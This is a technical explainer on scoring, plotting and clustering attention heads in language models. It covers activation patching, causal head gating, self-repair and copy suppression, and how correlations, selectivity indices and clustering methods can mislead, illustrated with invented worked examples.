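The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying a clean output into the corrupted run tests whether the head is enough to restore some of the answer, and copying a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the model needs the head. Only the first test detects two heads that can each supply the answer alone, and only the second detects two heads that have to act together. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, which does not follow when two heads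 have to act together.

Researchers can also separate a head's direct effect from its indirect effect through later layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this by swapping the head's contribution only in the final residual stream, after every layer has run. The resulting change is the direct effect, and subtracting it from the effect of ordinary patching gives the indirect effect.

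*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a head's total effect, as measured by patching, also includes interactions, meaning the degree to which the head's influence depends on the state of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the head's original and replacement outputs. They are negligible when the model responds almost linearly between the two, so similar prompts usually give results that are easier to interpret.

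Exact patching takes a lot of compute because every head needs its own run on every prompt. With 1,024 heads and 200 prompts, it needs more than 200,000 runs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared exact patching with an approximation that needs less compute on a problem of this size, using indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and noise determined their order. The approximation is useful for finding a shortlist but unreliable for ordering heads whose effects are near zero. According to the paper, it also misses heads that suppress an answer.

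### Scores from the weights alone

All the scores so far depend on particular prompts. MAPS, a method from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoids this by reading a head's function from its weights. It computes a large matrix with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary,

M = E · W_VO · U,

where E turns tokens into vectors, W_VO combines the head's value and output matrices, and U turns vectors into token scores. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how strongly the head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France". To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva count how often the right capital is among the highest-scoring tokens in the country's row. If this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, they say that the head implements the relation.

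For most of the relations tested in Llama-3.1 8B, MAPS scores had correlations of 0.7 or more with what the heads wrote on real prompts. In one model, removing the country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. However, MAPS ignores the query-key part of the head, so it can't show whether the head would ever attend to "France". It also misses functions that don't map one token to another, such as passing a signal to a later head. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt as usual.

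### Self-repair

Removing one head at a time underestimates the effect of heads whose function other components can take over. Suppose two heads do the same job. Removing either one alone lowers the model's performance by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.90. The effect table lists 0.05 for each, so a plot puts them near the origin, among heads that do almost nothing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a version of this in whole attention layers. When they removed one layer while a model was recalling a fact, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

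*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads by comparing each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the fall in that score after resample ablation. If a head contributes 1.0 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.3, other components have made up 0.7. Across a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. Part of it comes from normalisation, because removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

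The best-documented case of attention heads compensating for removed ones is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name-mover heads changes the score difference between the names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

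To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads S:

backup score of u = (size of u's effect without S) − (size of u's effect with S).

In the invented example, the second head would score 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. On GPT-2 small, this score ranks a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation and 50% for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not merely to how badly the model performs. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because earlier researchers found the eight backups by removing the same three heads. The larger practical limitation is that the researcher needs to know which heads to remove first.

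It is less clear whether these components switch on when another fails. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two opposing heads, which lower the score of a name that the model is about to predict. When the name movers are missing, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the opposing heads suppress it less and the score partly recovers, even if no other component takes over the name movers' function.

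Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works this way. They varied the strength of a few important neurons in four models and measured how other components responded. Of 81 components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, including 52 "counterweights" that had been opposing the important neurons all along. If a component switched on only after a failure, its response would have stayed flat and then risen. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task also responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

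This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is reduced opposition. It doesn't rule out dormant backups, because three of the ten heads did not fit the pattern and most of the data are about single neurons and other small components in one true-or-false task. An effect table can reveal a counterweight, because it has a negative effect in the intact model, but a fully dormant backup has an effect of zero and is indistinguishable from a useless head.

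One head can also replace another in a function during training. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160m through 300 billion tokens of training and found that one name-mover head suddenly stopped acting as a name mover after about 30 billion. Near the end, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function while another head gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. They suggest that self-repair may contribute to this, but did not test it.

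### Causal head gating

Testing every pair of heads would reveal simple backups, but 1,024 heads form more than 500,000 pairs. Researchers can instead remove random groups of heads and estimate individual effects from the results, or adjust all the heads at once. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 is the same as zero ablation. The model's weights stay fixed, so the method learns only one number per head.

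The method has three steps:

1. Adjust all the gates together to make the correct text in a dataset as likely as possible. Gates on harmful heads fall, but the gate on a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere.
2. Starting from the result, fit the gates again with a small pressure towards 1. Call the final values G⁺.
3. Go back to the result of step 1 and fit the gates with a small pressure towards 0. Call these values G⁻.

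The loss for a set of gates G is

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ_h log(G_h / (1 − G_h)),

where x is a prompt and y is the correct continuation. The first term measures performance on the task, and the second supplies the pressure. The coefficient λ is zero in step 1, positive in step 2 and negative in step 3. Nam and colleagues limit the second term so that it can't outweigh the first. A gate on an unimportant head therefore follows the pressure in both directions, while a gate on an important head resists it in one of them.

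| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.1 has an irrelevance score of 0.81 and a score of 0.1 for each of the other two labels. Interfering heads correspond to opposing heads in an effect table, except that the label depends on the gates of all the other heads.

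Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematical problems, common-sense questions and a set of syntax tasks. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. On mathematics, 53% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 27% on common sense and 26% on syntax. The researchers suggest that mathematics needs more heads because the problems are more complex. The mathematical answers also contain written-out reasoning and formatting, so the mathematics task probably covers more separate skills than the other two.

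To validate the labels, the researchers started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. The correct text had become more likely by the time all the interfering heads were removed. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of removal, but only under nearly the same conditions in which the gates were fitted. A more independent check used activation patching on two groups of tasks, including simple word tasks such as giving antonyms. Heads that patching identified as important had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. This comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could look essential in one fit and irrelevant in another.

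The most important result for anyone who wants to label heads is that the heads receiving each label changed from seed to seed. The overall proportions of the three labels were very similar across the four models, and the table gives the range.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

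Redundancy would produce this pattern. With the invented pair of heads, the pressure towards 0 would close one gate and leave the other open, since the model needs only one of the heads. The first head would count as irrelevant and the second as facilitating, and another seed could reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The fitting procedure could also cause some of the variation. In either case, a single run isn't enough to call a head irrelevant.

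A contrastive version looks for heads that serve one form of a task and not another. The researchers fitted gates to preserve performance when a prompt gave instructions but destroy it when the prompt gave ten examples, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When they tried to remove only the ability to follow instructions, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and from 98% to 92% with examples. When they tried to remove only the ability to use examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also fell to 21% with instructions. The two abilities were therefore partly separable, and how separable they were depended on the task and on which ability the researchers tried to keep.

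### Matching scores to claims

| Score | Claim that a high value can support |
|---|---|
| Induction score | On repeated random text, the head attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current one |
| Direct logit attribution | The head's output directly favours the right answer over the wrong one |
| Zero ablation | The model does worse on the task when the head writes nothing |
| Mean or resample ablation | The model's performance depends on how the head's output varies across the reference prompts |
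| Activation patching | The head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer |
| MAPS | The head would promote certain tokens if it attended to certain others |
| Backup score | The head matters more after the removal of a particular set of heads |
| Facilitation score from causal head gating | The head belongs to at least one set of heads that is enough for the task |

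## Plotting heads on two tasks and reading the plot

The simplest way to compare heads on two tasks is to draw a scatter plot from two columns of the effect table. Each head is one point, with its effect on task A on the horizontal axis and its effect on task B on the vertical axis. Lines at zero separate helpful effects from harmful ones, and a diagonal line marks equal effects on both tasks. A point's distance from the origin shows how much the head matters, and its direction shows whether it matters mostly for A, mostly for B or for both.

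### The regions of the plot

The six heads from the invented example occupy most of the possible regions.

| Head | Effect on A | Effect on B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Far out along the A axis |
| h2 | 0.03 | 0.55 | Far out along the B axis |
| h3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Near the diagonal, far from the origin |
| h4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | On the diagonal, close to the origin |
| h5 | −0.25 | −0.20 | Lower left, negative on both tasks |
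| h6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | On the A axis, close to the origin |

In a real model, most points usually form a dense cloud around the origin. Some of these heads may be irrelevant to both tasks, while self-repair or floor and ceiling effects may hide the importance of others.

Heads far out along one axis, such as h1 and h2, may be specialised, although a third task could change that classification.

A point near the diagonal and far from the origin, such as h3, represents a shared head. The head may do the same thing in both tasks, or it may have two unrelated functions that happen to matter equally. Being near the diagonal is not enough, since h4 is exactly on it but hardly affects either task.

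In the lower left are opposing heads such as h5, which may still help with something else.

Heads in the two remaining corners help with one task and hinder the other. None of the six is there, but the inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied would be just inside one of these corners, with large positive effects on names and slightly negative ones on colours. A head can end up here even if it does the same thing in both tasks. For example, a head that copies a city's name from the prompt helps when the question is about the prompt, but hinders when the prompt contains a false statement and the model should answer from memory.

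### Correlation, selectivity and scale

A correlation coefficient can be a misleading summary of the plot because a single head can change its sign. For the six heads, the correlation between A and B is 0.28, which suggests that heads that help with one task tend to help with the other. Without h5, an opposing head that is far below average on both tasks, the correlation is −0.16, which suggests the opposite.

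The number of inactive heads also affects the correlation. Adding 100 heads with no effect on either task raises it to 0.43 with h5 and to 0.36 without h5. The main reason is that h3 is now far from the average head on both axes, so its contribution outweighs that of the two specialists. A correlation over all the heads in a model can therefore be positive mainly because most heads have no effect on either task.

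A selectivity index instead gives each head its own number. If a and b are the head's effects on the two tasks, a common form is

S = (a − b) / (|a| + |b|).

The index is 1 if the head affects only A, −1 if it affects only B, and 0 if it affects both equally (assuming the effects are positive). The strong specialist h1 scores 0.94, but the weak head h6 scores 1.00, although its effect on A is a tenth as large. If a new set of prompts gave h6 an effect of 0.02 on B, its index would fall to 0.50. The same increase would lower h1's index only to 0.88.

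Negative effects cause a different problem. The index for h5 is −0.11, the same as for a head that *helps* with A by 0.20 and with B by 0.25. When the two effects have opposite signs, the index is always 1 or −1, so a head that improves A by 0.01 and harms B by 0.50 counts as a perfect specialist in A. Plotting the index against |a| + |b| shows which heads are weak, but the original effects are still needed to determine the signs.

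A head's position relative to the diagonal depends on the units. The invented effects are fractions of baseline performance. If the baseline is 80% on A and 40% on B, removing h3 lowers performance by 32 percentage points on A and about 15 on B. Switching to percentage points puts h3 well below the diagonal and raises its selectivity index from 0.03 to 0.36, although the head itself is unchanged. Heads exactly on an axis stay there, and the correlation is the same in either set of units, so a reader could not detect the difference from either.

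The diagonal is easiest to interpret when both axes show the same measurement under two conditions. *Copy Suppression* has such a plot for the name task in GPT-2 small. The horizontal axis shows how much each later head directly adds to the score difference between the names, and the vertical axis shows how much it adds after the main name movers are removed. Heads above the diagonal contribute to self-repair. Among these, opposing heads are on the left and backup heads are further right.

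### Two kinds of opposing head on one plot

By 2023, researchers had found heads that lower the score of the right answer in two quite different settings. A few heads do this to the correct name in the name task. On repeated random tokens, "anti-induction" heads do it to the token that an induction head would promote. *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023) gives the example "Barack Obama … Barack", where an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely to come next.

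McDougall, Conmy and colleagues suspected that these were the same heads doing the same thing. In *Copy Suppression* they gave each head in several GPT, Pythia and SoLU models two scores:

- copy-suppression score = −(direct effect on the correct name's logit)
- anti-induction score = −(direct effect on the repeated token's logit)

Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect. Because of the minus signs, a head that lowers the correct name's logit by 2 has a copy-suppression score of +2. The signs are therefore the reverse of those in an effect table, and heads that lower the logits of both answers are in the upper right.

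The researchers found a strong correlation between the two scores among heads where both were positive, but did not give a coefficient. In GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) ranked highest on both.

They concluded that the behaviour is not specific to the name task. Random tokens have no grammar, people, giver or recipient, so a head that relied on such details would have nothing to use. They explain the behaviour by an algorithm they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

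The same algorithm would produce both scores. In the name task, name movers promote "Mary" and L10H7 partly cancels this. On repeated random tokens, it partly cancels what the induction heads promote. The promoted token is correct in both cases, so the head appears harmful. On ordinary text, however, L10H7 reduces the model's loss on average. Its position on the plot partly results from choosing two tasks in which copying is the correct strategy.

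The correlation is weaker evidence than L10H7's position, because the plot combines heads from several models. Suppose one model has heads with scores of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and another has heads with scores of (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). The correlation is −1 within each model but 0.57 over all four heads, because every score in the first model is larger. A similar difference between models could have contributed to the correlation here, since the researchers found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. They coloured the points by model, so readers can check whether the pattern also holds within each one.

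### Copy suppression on ordinary text

Results on two narrow tasks can't show what a head does elsewhere, so the researchers also tested L10H7 on a large sample of web pages. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with average values. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by how much the model's predictions changed.

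That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. When the researchers measured absolute changes in loss instead, the reduced version preserved only 45%. A stricter version, which calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each token, preserved 25%. This rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and adjusted the attention to each token. Parts of the procedure also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Still, in a sample from the 5% of examples where L10H7 reduced the loss most, 80% met all the criteria for copy suppression. The inference from the plot seems right for this head.

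This does not hold for every opposing head. The 2024 version of *Copy Suppression* plots anti-induction scores against copy-suppression scores on web text, and some heads score highly on only one of them. Copy suppression was much weaker in two Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some heads suppressed copying on web text but not on repeated random tokens. In the name task, these models had no clear division between helpful and opposing heads. The blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that the researchers found no head as clean as L10H7 in larger models.

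Studies from 2025 looked at a related conflict, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile three earlier papers, including the one on copy suppression. They found that heads which favour the factual answer do so by suppressing copying in general, since strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts. But the heads' behaviour depended on the subject matter, and more so in larger models.

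*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman et al., 2025) describes such heads differently, as regulators that penalise copying a false statement and reward copying a true one. If that is correct, these heads do not suppress all copying. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski et al., 2025) found that an ablation proposed for this conflict did not work on subjects rare in the original data, and that its effect also varied with the model and prompt structure. So a head can use a fairly general algorithm and still have very different effects on different tasks.

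### Token copying and concept copying

The plots in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) suggest the opposite conclusion, that two similar-looking behaviours depend mostly on different heads. A model can copy "waxwing" one token at a time, as "w", "ax" and "wing", or as a whole word. Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the same heads do both.

To test for copying whole words, they used prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a word or name of several tokens. The prompt then repeats the random tokens and the first token of the word. They took a head's output at the last random token before the repeated word, and patched it into a prompt whose first half consisted of different random tokens. If c₁ and c₂ are the first two tokens of the word, then

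concept-copying score = average of P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without it).

Because c₂ comes after the next token, c₁, a head that copies one token at a time should have little effect on the probability of c₂, while a head that carries the whole word should raise it. The token-copying score is the change in P(r₁) when the same procedure is run with random tokens r₁, r₂, … in place of the word. As a control, Feucht and colleagues also measured the change in P(r₂). The largest effects were at least three times smaller than for real words and names, so the concept-copying heads do not simply copy any two tokens in a row.

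In the scatter plots, the two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B. Few heads, if any, scored highly on both, though each model had a few that ranked in the top 64 for both. In Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token-copying score also attended to the ends of words, as concept copiers do. The researchers suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

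They then tested the separation by mean ablation. The model saw a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, which contained the same words, their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Another version used meaningless strings of tokens. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
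| Top token copiers | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Top concept copiers | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The middle column shows how a task can fail to reveal either group. The model can copy English words by either route, so if one group is removed, it can still copy them using the other. An effect table with only this task would put both groups near the origin.

With 32 token copiers removed, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it would normally have copied. For example, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest of the sentence. When Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a short Python loop to copy, it wrote different code that did the same thing. The other models' rewritten code was not equivalent to the original.

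The separation was less clear in two models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token copiers also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept copiers damaged nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on much less data. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words, because copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same operation.

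These exceptions show that correlation is a poor guide to separation under ablation. OLMo and Pythia had negatively correlated scores, which suggests a clean separation, but Llama-3-8B separated better even though its scores were uncorrelated. The overlap between the highest-scoring heads was a better guide, and it was larger in OLMo and Pythia when the lists of top heads were short.

A positive correlation can mislead too. Feucht and colleagues also compared concept-copying scores with scores for function-vector heads, which carry information about what task the prompt demonstrates. The two had a weak positive correlation in every model. It was strongest in the two Llama models, where one extreme head ranked first on both scores. But patching the two groups had different effects on translation:

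- Patching concept copiers from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made Llama-2-7B produce the Chinese word for "child". The meaning changed and the language stayed the same.
- Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made it answer in English, with the meaning unchanged. This did not work for every pair of languages, and patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not switch the output to Italian.

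Removing either group damages translation because the model needs both the word and the language. Ablation scores for translation would therefore make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Colour, size, log axes and error bars

Colour is most useful for a variable that could explain the pattern, such as the head's layer, the model it belongs to or its effect on a third task. Colouring the six invented heads by their effect on task C would show that h3 matters there too and h5 does not. The head selector in HeadVis, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets users set both axes and the colour to any measure of a head. Labelling a few extreme heads also helps readers find them in other plots.

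The size of a point is harder to judge than its position, so size is a poor choice for showing the main result. It is better used to show the number of prompts behind each estimate, particularly if some heads have much less data than others. Transparent points or a density map are clearer than solid points near the origin, where hundreds of heads overlap.

Log axes help when a few heads are far stronger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the highest concept-copying score was about ten times the second-highest, so an ordinary axis would squeeze almost every other head into a narrow band near zero. On log axes, heads with the same ratio between their two effects are the same distance from the diagonal. A head with effects of 0.60 and 0.02 would therefore look as selective as one with 0.06 and 0.002, a weakness the selectivity index shares. Log axes also can't show zero or negative values, so h5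 and h6 would disappear from the plot. A symmetric log scale, which is linear near zero and logarithmic further out, keeps them. The width of the linear part should roughly match the measurement noise, or the scale will spread random variation across the plot.

Error bars matter most for points near an axis, near the diagonal or near the origin, where a small change would alter the label. Suppose every invented effect has a standard error of 0.02 and the two tasks use separate prompts. The standard error of a − b is then √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028, and the 95% intervals are:

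| Head | a − b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| h3 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| h6 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

The difference for h1 is clear. The data for h3 are consistent with equal effects, and those for h6 barely distinguish it from a head with no preference. In a plot with a thousand heads, error bars on every point would be unreadable, so drawing them for the labelled heads and showing a typical one in a corner is usually enough.

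A short error bar means only that the average effect is precisely estimated. The head may still help on some prompts and hinder on others. On web text, *Copy Suppression* reports that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads were harmful on most tokens, although their average effect was helpful. A small plot of per-prompt effects for each head of interest would show this variation.

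Choosing the most extreme points also exaggerates their effects, because some of them are extreme by luck. Measuring the chosen heads again on new prompts corrects this. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy names, does so. The researchers selected heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, and fixed the list before measuring the effects they report. They also used different names and sentence templates for selection and testing, so a head could not do well merely because the wording was repeated.

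## Grouping heads over many tasks

A scatter plot compares two tasks at a time, so a table with six tasks would need 15 plots. To compare heads on all the tasks at once, researchers treat each row of the effect table as a head's profile and look for heads with similar profiles. They usually draw the table as a heatmap, calculate correlations, choose a measure of distance between heads, and then sort the heads into clusters or plot them in two dimensions. The clusters come from the table itself, unlike the eight functions that Ma and colleagues fixed in advance. But the result depends on the distance measure and the method, and a clustering algorithm returns clusters even if the heads don't form natural groups.

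### Heatmaps and correlations

A heatmap replaces the numbers in the effect table with colours. Effects can be negative, so the neutral colour should be at zero, with one colour for heads that help and another for heads that hinder. Similar heads are hard to spot when they are scattered through the layers, so most software puts similar rows next to each other. This reordering makes any table look more structured, even a table of random numbers.

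Correlations between columns indicate which tasks depend on the same heads. For the six invented heads, the correlation is 0.28 between tasks A and B, 0.42 between A and C, and 0.48 between B and C. The correlation between A and C falls to 0.13 without h3, the only head with a large effect on C.

Similar columns also affect the comparison of heads. If a table has three versions of an arithmetic task and one translation task, arithmetic counts three times in most distance measures, and heads that differ only in translation will look alike. Many researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that tasks with large effects don't dominate, but this enlarges the noise in a column where few heads have any effect.

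### Which heads are close to each other

The two most common measures compare the profiles a and b of two heads over all tasks t:

- Euclidean distance = √Σ(a_t − b_t)²
- cosine similarity = Σ a_t b_t / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √Σ a_t²

Euclidean distance depends on both the size and the pattern of the effects. Cosine similarity ignores size. It is 1 if one profile is a scaled-up copy of the other, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The two measures group the invented heads quite differently.

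| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| h4 and h6 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| h4 and h3 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| h6 and h1 | 0.54 | 0.999 |
| h4 and h5 | 0.38 | −0.88 |

Heads h4 and h6 are close in Euclidean distance because both have weak effects. Cosine similarity instead groups h4 with the shared head h3, and h6 with the specialist h1.

Cosine similarity seems better for finding specialised and shared heads, but like the selectivity index, it is unreliable for weak heads. With the same standard error of 0.02 as before, a new set of prompts could easily change h6's profile from (0.06, 0, 0) to (0.04, 0.02, 0.02). Its similarity would then fall to 0.84 with h1 and rise to 0.96 with h3, so it would switch groups. It is safer to leave out heads whose effects are within the noise before using this measure.

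A third option, the correlation between two rows, first subtracts each head's own average. This makes it a poor choice for finding shared heads, because a shared head is one with a similar effect on every task. After the subtraction, h3's profile shows only that its effect on A is slightly larger than on C, and its correlation with the specialist h1 is 0.81.

### Clustering and projection methods

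K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, k. It assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with every head in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. With Euclidean distance, the first merge in the example joins h4 and h6. The next merge adds h5, the opposing head, because it is closer to the weak heads than to any strong one.

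Projection methods draw the heads as points in two dimensions instead of assigning them to groups. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combination of tasks on which the heads differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The weights are called loadings. Multidimensional scaling arranges the points so that the distances between them match the original distances between heads as closely as possible. UMAP arranges them so that each head's nearest neighbours tend to stay near it.

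| Method | What it preserves | What it can distort or miss |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Closeness to a group's average | Long or very unequal groups, and gradual change |
| Hierarchical clustering | The order in which heads merge | Groups affected by a bad early merge, which is permanent |
| PCA | The directions with the most variation | Small groups that differ in other directions |
| Multidimensional scaling | Overall distances between heads | Individual distances that don't fit in two dimensions |
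| UMAP | Near neighbours | Distances between groups, and how dense each group is |

Of these three methods, only PCA has axes with a direct meaning, because each axis is a list of weights on the tasks. A map from multidimensional scaling can be rotated or flipped without changing the distances between heads, and the horizontal and vertical positions on a UMAP plot have no meaning by themselves.

### Why the first component often reflects overall importance

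The first principal component accounts for about 60% of the variation among the six invented heads when the columns are standardised. Its loadings are 0.53 on A, 0.57 on B and 0.63 on C, so a head's score is close to its average effect. The shared head h3 scores highest and the opposing head h5 lowest.

This is a common result. If every pair of tasks is positively correlated, the first component has the same sign on all of them. Correlations in effect tables tend to be positive because some heads matter for almost any text and because the many inactive heads raise the correlations, as they do in a two-task plot.

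The second component accounts for 24% of the variation and mainly contrasts A with B. Head h1 scores 1.6 on it, h2 scores −1.3, and the other four heads score between −0.25 and 0.15. Removing the first component therefore makes the two specialists easier to see. But this also removes most of what distinguishes the shared head from the weak and opposing ones, so a researcher looking for shared heads needs to keep the first component.

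### Two maps of BERT heads

Researchers drew maps of heads before effect tables were common. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compared the 144 heads of BERT's smaller version on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. At each token, they measured how far apart two heads' attention weights p and q were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2,

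where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero if the heads attend identically and largest if they attend to entirely different tokens. Clark and colleagues added it up over all tokens and used multidimensional scaling to draw the map. Several clear clusters appeared, and heads in the same layer were often close together.

Some of this similarity may have little to do with function, because idle heads often attend to a default token. In BERT, this seems to be the token that separates passages. According to Clark and colleagues, that token received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, and changing that attention hardly affected the model's output. Two heads with different functions could therefore be close together on the map because both are usually idle.

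Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered the 384 heads of the larger BERT model. They described each head by 21 numbers, including how much it attends to the current token, to separators and punctuation, and to tokens at increasing distances. K-means with four clusters gave one group that attends mostly to nearby tokens, one that spreads its attention widely, one that concentrates on separators and punctuation, and one that mixes the last two patterns.

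To test stability, Guan and colleagues refitted the clusters ten times on random halves of the data and counted the heads that always received the same label. Between 94% and 96% of heads did so in the original model and in three versions trained further on particular tasks. However, three or five clusters were also stable. The researchers chose four because a two-dimensional plot seemed to contain four groups and because they could interpret them.

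Both studies group heads by where they attend, not by the effect of removing them. Guan and colleagues then removed whole clusters and tested the model on questions about a passage. Accuracy fell from 83% to 5% without the heads that attend nearby, but only to 80% without the widely attending heads, a group of about the same size. The groups therefore differed greatly in importance for this task, but removing a whole group does not show whether its heads have similar effects individually.

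The method of removal also mattered. Zeroing the attention of the heads that concentrate on separators and punctuation lowered performance by 1.4 percentage points. Making the same heads attend evenly to every token lowered performance by 30 points, probably because heads that had contributed very little now added irrelevant information.

### Grouping heads by how they develop

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, grouped heads by their development during training. They used a small model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. At many points in training, they made small random changes to one head's weights and measured how much the loss typically rose:

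coefficient = nβ × (average loss after the changes − loss before them).

Here nβ is a scale fixed at 30, and the sampling procedure favours changes that keep the loss low and the weights close to their original values. The coefficient is low if many changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The researchers interpret it as measuring how much information the head's weights contain. By the end of training, induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low coefficients, while "multigram" heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens, had higher ones.

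Each head then had two curves over the course of training, one for general text and one for computer code. Wang and colleagues grouped the combined curves with hierarchical clustering and with k-means using three distances. One distance compares the shapes of the curves and ignores their height.

In the second layer, all the methods separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs. One pair specialised in closing brackets, but the researchers found no obvious difference in function between the other two pairs. In the first layer, the result depended more on the method. With two clusters, four heads separated from the rest: the two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and an unusual multigram head. With three clusters, either the current-token head or the unusual multigram head split off, depending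 on the algorithm.

The split in the second layer is fairly good evidence that the curves reflect function. A random division of eight heads into groups of two and six would have only a 1 in 28 chance of isolating the two induction heads. The agreement between clustering algorithms adds less evidence, because they all used the same curves. "Multigram" was the label for every head that did not fit another type, so a cluster of multigram heads could contain several functions.

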